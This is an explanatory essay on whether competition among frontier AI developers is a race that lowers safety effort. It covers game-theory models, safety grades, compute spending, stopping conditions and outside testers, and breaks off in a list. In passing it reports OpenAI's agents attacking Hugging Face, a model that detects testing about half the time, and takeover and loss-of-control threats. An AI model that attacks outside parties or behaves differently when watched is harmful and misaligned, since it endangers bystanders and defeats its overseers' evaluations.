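# Competition between AI developers, its effect on safety, and whether coordination technology can change the outcome

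## The claim and the background it needs

A few companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. People who write about the industry often call this competition a race. Many describe it as a race between groups that build AI that makes people more capable and groups that build AI that replaces human labour, or between groups that put safety first and groups that put speed first.

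A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability means what a model can do, and compute is the processing power a developer uses to train and run its models. Safety effort is the compute, staff and time a developer devotes to making its systems safe and testing them, instead of to advancing capability or serving customers. A race is a contest in which a developer's reward depends on arriving before its rivals as well as on how good its product is.

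### Five premises and their authors

No one author makes the whole claim. It is a composite of several people's views, and it comes apart into five premises:

1. Developers, or the systems they build, fall into two kinds.
2. The two kinds are in a race.
3. Competition lowers safety effort and favours AI that replaces labour.
4. Coordination between rivals could change the result.
5. The tools for coordination can be ready, and in use, in time.

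The nearest thing to a full statement of the claim is *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. Kulveit contrasted people who build "coordination technology and human-empowering AI" with those who want to make human labour worthless as fast as possible, and thought the matter "likely boils down to a race". The post implies that coordination could help, since one side is building coordination technology (technical tools that help rivals find, make, check and keep agreements), but it does not mention safety effort. One reader replied that the first group had almost no chance of winning.

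Kulveit was answering Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim is the "full automation of all work", as reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). Writing for the company in *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) described much the same two products: agents that automate entire jobs and tools that assist the people who do them. They called the choice between the two false, because somebody will build the agents anyway. Drago replied in *Technocalvinism*, published by the Cosmos Institute three weeks later, that people have steered technology before and can do so again. He defined augmentative AI as systems that help a person complete a task without replacing the person. The two sides agree that both kinds of product exist but disagree about whether anyone can choose between them. The line between the products is less clear than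 either essay suggests. In a paper on AI that benefits workers, Brookings (2026) gives the example of an electric cable stripper that replaces a hand stripper. The tool raises output per hour and may make the worker's expertise more useful, but higher output could also lower the price of the work.

An older version of the first premise concerns safety. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI means AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, quoted the promise in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) as an attempt to avoid a harmful race.

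They are also the main source for the safety half of the third premise. A company that cuts safety spending to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. This holds even if safety work speeds up progress, as long as the next best use of the same money would speed it up more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the blunter claim that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and that a race would take both time and resources away from safety research.

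The labour half again comes from Mechanize. Barnett and colleagues compared a cleaner using a vacuum, who still has to be in the room, to a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms without workers. They concluded that AI that fully substitutes for people will be far more competitive, and they welcomed this. The third premise therefore draws on both a warning and a sales argument, whose authors want opposite outcomes.

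Askell and colleagues held that companies could escape the problem by cooperating on safety while still competing in research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, made a similar case for states, though they denied that a race to AGI had yet begun. The fifth premise comes chiefly from Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which proposes automated negotiation to help laboratories and nations find alternatives to racing. Forethought, a research organisation, holds that people can deliberately speed up the development of such tools, and that a gain of even a few months could matter if a protective capability then arrived before the danger it addresses. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* supports the same kind of tool. Both make a case for building these tools, but it is much less certain that rivals in a hurry would use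 them.

### Two distinctions inside one claim

The claim distinguishes developers by how careful they are and, separately, by what they build. A safety-minded developer accepts measurable commercial cost to lower risk, while a capability-focused developer gives up speed or capability for safety only when law or customers require it. Human-empowering AI makes what people can do more valuable, so they stay necessary and in charge. Labour-replacing AI does work from start to finish, so an employer no longer needs the person who did it.

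What a developer builds and how carefully it builds can vary independently. One company might test a model for months and then sell it as a replacement for a whole accounts department, while another sells a modest writing aid without testing it. Kulveit sorted people by what they build, whereas OpenAI's 2018 promise was about how carefully a project builds.

The incentives differ too. A developer skimps on safety because other people will bear much of the harm and because a rival may get ahead. It builds labour-replacing AI because customers will pay for it, and if Barnett and colleagues are right about that, a developer with no rivals would have the same reason. An agreement among developers to test more thoroughly could succeed completely without changing the pressure to replace labour. The two problems overlap somewhat, since Askell and colleagues list joblessness among the wider social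 risks that a responsible developer should study, but evidence for one half of the third premise is not evidence for the other.

### Externalities

An externality is an effect of an activity on people outside the transaction. Askell and colleagues gave the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. The fault put pedestrians and other drivers at risk as well as the people inside the cars. A company that does not have to pay for such harm will spend too little on preventing it.

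Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not reduce safety to a bare minimum. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and customers already make these companies pay for much of the damage their products cause. They expected the same pressures to be weaker for AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, regulators have trouble measuring it, and a large enough accident could cost more than any company or insurer could cover.

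*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same problem with a model of *N* identical laboratories. A laboratory that speeds up adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt them all, but it bears only one *N*th of the added risk. With five laboratories, the other four bear four-fifths of it. The hazard externality is the part of the catastrophe risk created by one developer's speed that falls on everyone else. The model compares racing with what would maximise the laboratories' joint profit, so any harm to the public would be additional.

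### Careful or fast: two games

Whether coordination can help depends on what each laboratory gains and loses, as a small table can show. Two laboratories, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers measure how much each laboratory values the outcome, and higher is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used these numbers, mainly with states in mind, to set out the view they were arguing against.

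| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Speed is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so speed is its dominant strategy too. Both go fast and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This outcome is stable because neither laboratory can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short.

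Now raise the value of the outcome in which both are careful from 3 to 5, and leave everything else as it was.

| Assurance game | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A now does better by being careful too, getting 5 instead of 4. If B is fast, A still does better by being fast. Neither choice is dominant any more, and the game has two equilibria, one with both careful and one with both fast. It is also called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma.

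A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. Askell and colleagues compared the expected values of A's two options. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Being careful is worth 5*p* to A, and being fast is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so being careful is better when *p* is above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same comparison requires *p* to be above 2, which is impossible, so a laboratory would go fast even if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

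This matters a great deal for the fourth premise. In an assurance game, rivals mostly need good reason to be confident in each other, and verification (checking that a party keeps to an agreement without relying on its word) could provide it. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification has to be combined with something that changes the payoffs. A penalty that cut the payoff for going fast alone from 4 to below 3 would turn the first table into an assurance game, as the change above does.

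Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum modelled competition between AI developers as an assurance game by changing three of the original numbers. They lowered the value of racing together from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. They raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because of the benefits of cooperating. On those figures, restraint is A's better choice if A is only a little over one-third sure that B will hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned, though, that only the order of their numbers matters, so the thresholds are illustrations and not estimates. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about states racing to build superintelligence, also favours the assurance game, arguing that the danger itself makes cooperation the better choice. It is more pessimistic about changing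 the payoffs afterwards, and holds that no realistic commitment between states could do so if their survival were at stake.

Some payoffs produce no dilemma. In one round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, so both are better off being unsafe. The conflict appears only because unsafe play builds up a player's own risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding ruin. The two outcomes are equal when the risk of ruin is about 13 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, both players do better if they both race, and at 30 per cent they both do worse. Two developers who disagree that widely about the danger will also disagree about which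 game they are playing, so some of the argument about racing is about the size of the risk.

The tables also leave out a good deal. Askell and colleagues pointed out that real companies can be more or less careful, can neglect safety unintentionally, and may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. Companies also interact repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

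### The position in late 2026

In October 2026 the main frontier developers in the United States were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, while DeepSeek, Xiaomi and other Chinese companies released models that anyone could download. Capability was rising fast. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-4, released in March 2023 by OpenAI, the estimate was a few minutes. For the leading models it has since grown to hours. The laboratories also reported that AI was doing more of their own research. In October 2025 OpenAI had announced that it aimed to have an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, and both companies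 released new flagship models that month.

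## Whether AI development is a race

Two drug companies looking for the same patentable molecule are in a race. The search ends when one of them files, the first to file takes most of the reward, and the law stops the loser from copying the winner. These features give three tests for any contest that people call a race:

1. There is a finish line, a point at which the contest ends.
2. Most of the prize goes to whoever gets there first.
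3. Rivals cannot quickly copy the leader.

Ordinary market competition usually fails all three tests for a race. A supermarket that opens a month after its rival loses a month of sales, and the two then compete on price and quality for years. But a contest that fails the tests is not necessarily safe. An arms race, in which each side builds up its forces because it fears the other, can go on for decades without a finish line and still be extremely dangerous.

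Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why there is no such thing as a GDP race. They think the only goal that could make AI development a race is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control over everyone else.

### The case that it is not a race

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that "race" is the wrong word. They write about the United States and China, but much of their evidence concerns companies.

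Companies have no obvious finish line. If OpenAI met its target of a fully automated AI researcher, its competitors could keep training and selling models the next day. It is also unclear whether the first company would take most of the prize. Some products, such as telephone networks, become more useful as more people join them, which helps whoever is already ahead. Arbel and Tokson found few of these network effects in AI. Users switch between models according to cost and convenience, and many care about speed or reliability as much as intelligence. A senior Google engineer made a similar point in an internal memo titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Arbel and Tokson accepted that both sides have strong arguments and that a lasting advantage could still emerge.

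The United States and China are competing for power as well as revenue. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares the contest to the space race, which had a finish line in the Moon landing. Arbel and Tokson see no such finish line in military AI, because both sides would keep adding new capabilities. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying that rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson argue that politicians who want such a victory should say so openly.

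Their strongest argument is that developers can copy each other, which applies to both companies and countries. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up war rooms to work out DeepSeek's methods. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 16 million exchanges.

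Releasing a product can show competitors that a method works, even if the developer doesn't explain it. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024, but the release showed rivals that giving a model more time to reason would work. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and practical know-how, which rivals can't get by copying files. AI developers need advanced chips, so a country could keep a lead in computing power even if its algorithms leaked.

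### How far behind the copies are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured the delay by comparing the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026. For example, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scored about 152, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored about 153. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so one comparison cannot establish the lag to the nearest month.

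The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and, in October 2026, a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they are only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, even though Chinese companies make many of the best open models. They also leave out models that laboratories use internally but have not released. Even so, a lead of three to seven months is short compared with the 20 years that a patent typically lasts.

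### Whether automated research could make a small lead last

A lead of a few months might become durable if AI began to do AI research. Each model could help build a better one, and the leader might pull away before anyone could copy it. Arbel and Tokson consider this possibility, which they call recursive self-improvement, but argue that returns to research usually diminish, that hardware and electricity would slow the process, and that rivals would soon catch up once their own systems reached the same point.

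A rival that automates its research after the leader does will not necessarily catch up. Suppose that the leader automates four months before its rival, and that automation makes research ten times faster. By the time the rival automates, the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old speed. If both continue at the new speed, the rival stays four months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large as before. The gap closes only if progress becomes harder as capability increases, or if the rival copies or steals the leader's work.

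Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think theft is quite likely. They cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the highest level would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three. A state that feared falling behind could also sabotage or bomb a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would be decisive. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The advantage is worth having only if someone controls the AI that provides it. Very fast self-improvement makes losing control more likely, so there might be no human winner.

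They do not consider these points conclusive. Whether AI development is strictly a race, for companies or for countries, therefore depends heavily on an untested conjecture about automated research. If the conjecture is false, the companies are competing in a fast-moving market, and the United States and China are in something closer to an arms race.

### The case for racing, and the replies

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still want to go fast, because they expect a less careful rival to win otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument for states in four premises:

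1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Every country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Another country is already racing, or probably will.

Supporters add that AGI under human control would bring cures and economic growth, so it is better to have it sooner. They also say that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, so slower development would slow their work too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced US policy circles, argued that a large lead helps safety because the leader can use some of the extra time for safety work. A careful company can make the same argument for staying ahead of a careless one.

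Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four premises and argue that racing would still cost too much. They list five dangers:

- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions ends in collapse.
- People gradually hand control to AI because their competitors are doing so.

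Alignment, the technical work of making AI do what people intend, removes only the danger from AI with the wrong goals. Addressing the other dangers also requires laws, treaties and stronger institutions, which take time to develop.

Racing harms the technical work as well. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result. The need for time is a good reply to the argument that researchers need capable models, since they also need time to study those models.

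Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum returned to the costs with Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The three risks are that a rival overtakes the country that tried to win, that the race leads to war, and that people lose control of AI. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. They acknowledge reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war to prevent it. They are more confident in their reply to Aschenbrenner, whose plan requires China to hold back from a preventive attack while the United States pulls ahead, and a US government that would use its lead to improve safety. They saw little sign that the Trump administration was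 concerned about safety.

The expected gains from racing are smaller than they look, because even the first country to build AGI might not get a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race anyway, but they deny that it can be certain, because its own actions affect what its rival does. In 2025 they saw little government investment in frontier AI, many open-weight releases, and staff moving between laboratories and countries, all of which would be surprising in a real race. The October 2026 paper with Rendall found that China was still not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. There is some evidence of a race, though. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence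 with more than $53 billion of investment.

This reply is weaker for companies. They publicly release competing models every few months, so each has less reason to doubt that its rivals are trying to get ahead.

### How RAND's model reaches a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a simple model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*, which is smaller than *A* if being first is an advantage. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one-half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents catastrophic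 risk.

When both keep to the baseline, each expects (*A* + *B*)/2. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. It therefore gains by accelerating if:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. If it is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

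Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is one-quarter. The left side is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table gives the expected payoffs for one value of *c* below 20 and one above it.

| Choices | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for the faster, 30 for the slower | 50 for the faster, 10 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

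When the cost is 10, accelerating is better whatever the other country does, but when the cost is 30, it is better only if the other country accelerates too.

The expected loss can be thought of as the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 200, a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent expects a loss of 10, and one that puts it at 15 per cent expects a loss of 30. If the two were rivals, the more optimistic one would accelerate whatever the other did, and the more worried one would then do better by accelerating too, so one optimistic government is enough to start a race.

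Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has said the country must accept that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than imperfect alignment, according to Arbel and Tokson.

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that AGI is certain to arrive, that both countries have the same information and payoffs, and that governments direct what their companies do. It also assumes that accelerating always adds risk and always improves a country's chance of being first. The most important assumption is that the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Joining a race that a rival has started therefore adds no danger, so a country always does best to accelerate if its rival does. In the example above, if the second country's acceleration raised the cost by more than 20, that country would do better to stay at the baseline. Abraham and colleagues mention that the model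 could be extended so that the cost rises when both countries accelerate.

Another version of the model has many rounds. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If AGI seems far away, those returns matter more, and both countries can keep to the baseline as long as it yields more than accelerating. Where the prize outweighs the danger, countries find it harder to hold back if they believe AGI is close.

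A preprint by Roussel, Dung and colleagues, which has not been peer reviewed, allows one state to be ahead of the other and assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe when a state races. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, both prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. A state that is well ahead may also pause while the other sees a chance to overtake it. Racing is most tempting when the two are almost level, and less tempting when the winner gains less.

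Because open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models, a lead is less valuable, which should weaken the urge to race. But copying also keeps rivals close together, which strengthens that urge. Which effect is larger depends on how much the winner would gain, which is still unknown.

### How belief in a race can start one

Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because people act on it. A government that thinks it is in an AI race invests heavily, its rival sees the investment as a threat and responds, and each round of spending looks like proof that the race is real. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

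The effect depends on which game the rivals are playing. A laboratory's expectations about its rival don't change its best choice in a prisoner's dilemma, but they determine it in the assurance game described earlier, where caution is better only if the laboratory is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will be cautious too. A speech that lowers that confidence from 70 to 60 per cent is enough to make speed the better choice, and the rival then has a good reason to speed up too. Beliefs about the prize also matter, because a government convinced that the winner takes everything will see a larger gap between *A* and *B*, which can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

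American officials have encouraged both beliefs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation, did much of the lobbying, although some of the people involved probably believe what they say.

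It is less clear that this talk has changed what China does. Arbel and Tokson describe how it could, but give no example of a Chinese decision that resulted from it. The US government has not consistently acted as though it were in a race. It has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, and it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

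## Safety-minded and capability-focused developers

The argument for keeping ahead of a careless rival only works if people can tell which developers are careless. Because the test of a safety-minded developer is the cost it accepts, what a company gives up is better evidence than what it says about itself. An outsider could check four things:

1. The share of compute and staff that the company gives to safety.
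2. The conditions it has published for stopping training or holding back a release.
3. The access it gives to outside testers.
4. The costs it accepts for the sake of safety.

Only the last of these matches the definition directly. The others are easier to observe but also easier to fake, since a company can hire safety researchers and ignore them, or publish strict conditions and later rewrite them.

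### The AI Safety Index

The broadest outside comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technologies. The summer edition, published in July, was still the newest on the institute's website in early December.

It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute gathered public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded each area from A to F, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

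The table shows the results alongside what the reviewers found about each company's conditions for stopping. The scores run from 0 to 4 and come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Rank and developer | Overall result | Conditions for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Weakened its pledge to pause; thresholds are not quantitative |
| 2. OpenAI | C (2.28) | Weakened its pledge; leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group |
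| 3. Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Weakened its pledge; unclear who can halt a release without executives' consent |
| 4. Meta | Up from sixth | Weakened its pledge; no mechanism for auditing its framework |
| 5. Z.ai | Highest of three Chinese companies | No published framework |
| 6. Alibaba Cloud | Between Z.ai and xAI | No published framework |
| 7. xAI | F, down from fourth | Crossing a threshold does not trigger a decision about release |
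| 8. DeepSeek | F | No published framework |
| 9. Mistral | F | No full published framework |

Anthropic's score is only 0.65 above Google DeepMind's, less than one letter grade. The Index is therefore much better evidence of a difference between the top three and the bottom three than of the order within the top three. No company scored above C− on existential safety, meaning plans for preventing a catastrophe that could end or permanently cripple humanity. In the previous edition, every company got a D or an F in that area (Fortune, 2025).

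Low grades partly reflect unanswered surveys. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and Mistral objected that the method does not suit a company that releases open-weight models. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not cover the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face or developers' responses to it.

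### Compute and staff

Developers disclose only some of the resources they devote to safety, and most of the figures come from the developers themselves. The public record is longest for OpenAI. In 2023 it promised 20 per cent of its compute to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but insiders told Fortune (2024) that it did not keep the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that a group of about 30 people working on AGI safety had shrunk to about 16.

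The newer figures are harder to interpret. In *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate of the compute it uses to monitor its models. The 20 per cent is a share of the inference compute (the compute used to run models after training) that OpenAI monitors. If the monitored inference were a tenth of all the company's compute, monitoring would use 2 per cent of the total. In remarks quoted by the AI industry blogger thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he did not give a share.

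Current and former OpenAI employees told the Financial Times that the company was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, in a report that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, responded in February that long-term research took up most of the company's compute. Even if Chen is right, this doesn't show how much effort goes to safety, because long-term research includes a great deal of work on making models more capable.

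Anthropic's most recent staffing figures come from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He announced on 30 November that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding capabilities to safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These figures are also self-reported, and they show the direction of change but not the share of staff involved, because the size of the teams before and after is not given. For xAI, the only evidence comes from the Index's outside reviewers, who found no sign of a meaningful safety team.

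These numbers could be compared only if every developer reported safety compute as a share of its total compute, used the same definition of safety and let an auditor check the result. The definition would be contentious because some safety work, such as monitoring agents to stop them attacking strangers, also helps a company make a product that customers will accept.

### Conditions for stopping

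A strong stopping condition would set a measurable threshold, name a person with the authority to stop, and apply regardless of what rivals do. As the table shows, the leading frameworks fall short on all three counts. The third is the most revealing about a race, because a 2025 change to OpenAI's rules allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). This clause makes sense in an assurance game, where being careful alone is the worst outcome, but it also makes OpenAI's standard depend on that of its least careful serious rival.

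In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI is keeping it, because only OpenAI decides what is needed.

### Access for outside testers

On 12 September Amodei said that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-level access. Altman promised the same within hours. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports.

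The terms give the assessors real but limited independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI's agreement gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers have, chosen for each evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi judged this well short of the access Altman had promised.

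Outside testers' access also matters less if bad or inconclusive results don't affect the developer's decisions. Before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, outside testers found that it could detect that it was being tested about half the time, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

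### Willingness to bear cost

Both leading companies delayed training out of caution in 2026. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by four months, so a six-week delay gives up about a third of that lead.

The net slowdown can be much smaller than the announced one. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's own data on its restrictions on Astra-class models. The computing allocated to those models fell by 59.2 per cent, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Anthropic likewise continued smaller-scale research during its delay, and Amodei expected this to recover some of the lost time.

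Safety motives are also hard to separate from commercial ones. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing to 2027 and that Altman cited safety. But he also admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind in research, which could be a commercial reason to wait. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public.

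Some former employees of these companies reject the label "safety-minded". Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in September that neither company was acting responsibly. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left with a similar complaint. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Both men saw things that the Index's reviewers could not, though people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff.

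On this evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI meet the definition of a safety-minded developer for at least part of 2026. The definition is easy to meet, and a company can meet it one month but not the next.

### How distrust produced more laboratories

Several of today's competitors exist because their founders did not trust an earlier developer. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit counterweight to Google's dominance in AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* describes how safety researchers who disagreed with OpenAI's direction left to found Anthropic, which became its biggest competitor. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence.

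Companies founded to be careful have not always turned out that way, and xAI now has a failing grade. Researchers also leave AI companies for reasons other than safety. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Inherent, which raised $50 million to work on AI that improves itself, and Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million for similar research, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

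### Whether a careful developer raises standards

Anthropic's supporters defend its place at the frontier with an argument they call the "race to the top". They argue that a careful organisation could only offer advice without a leading model. With one, it can study the risks of the most capable systems first-hand. It can also show that a safety practice is commercially viable by adopting it and staying in business. Customers, employees and legislators can then ask why its rivals do not do the same.

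Altman's quick reply to Amodei in September is the best recent example, because no law required OpenAI to match the pledge, though OpenAI weakened the example by signing weaker terms two months later. Five companies have also published fuller safety frameworks, but they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so the law may be the reason. Developers can also influence each other to lower their standards. Anthropic, the highest-graded company, is among the four that weakened their pledges to pause, and some of the four cited competitors as a reason.

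The objection to safety-minded developers is that each one adds a competitor, and the others respond by going faster. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, became a leading tool for programmers, and Anthropic's reported annualised revenue passed $65 billion while OpenAI's was about $40 billion. OpenAI responded by winding down its video app and web browser and moving resources to its coding agent, Codex, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. Altman had already declared a "code red" over ChatGPT the previous December, after Google released Gemini 3 and while Anthropic was gaining ground in coding. New laboratories may also take safety researchers from the companies that need them most.

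These events are good evidence that Anthropic added pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure reduced safety effort. The projects that OpenAI cut were mostly products. Google was pressing OpenAI at the same time, and if Anthropic had never existed, another company might have won the same customers. Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- **Adoption.** If rivals copy a practice before any law requires it, and keep it when it costs them sales, the careful developer is probably raising standards.
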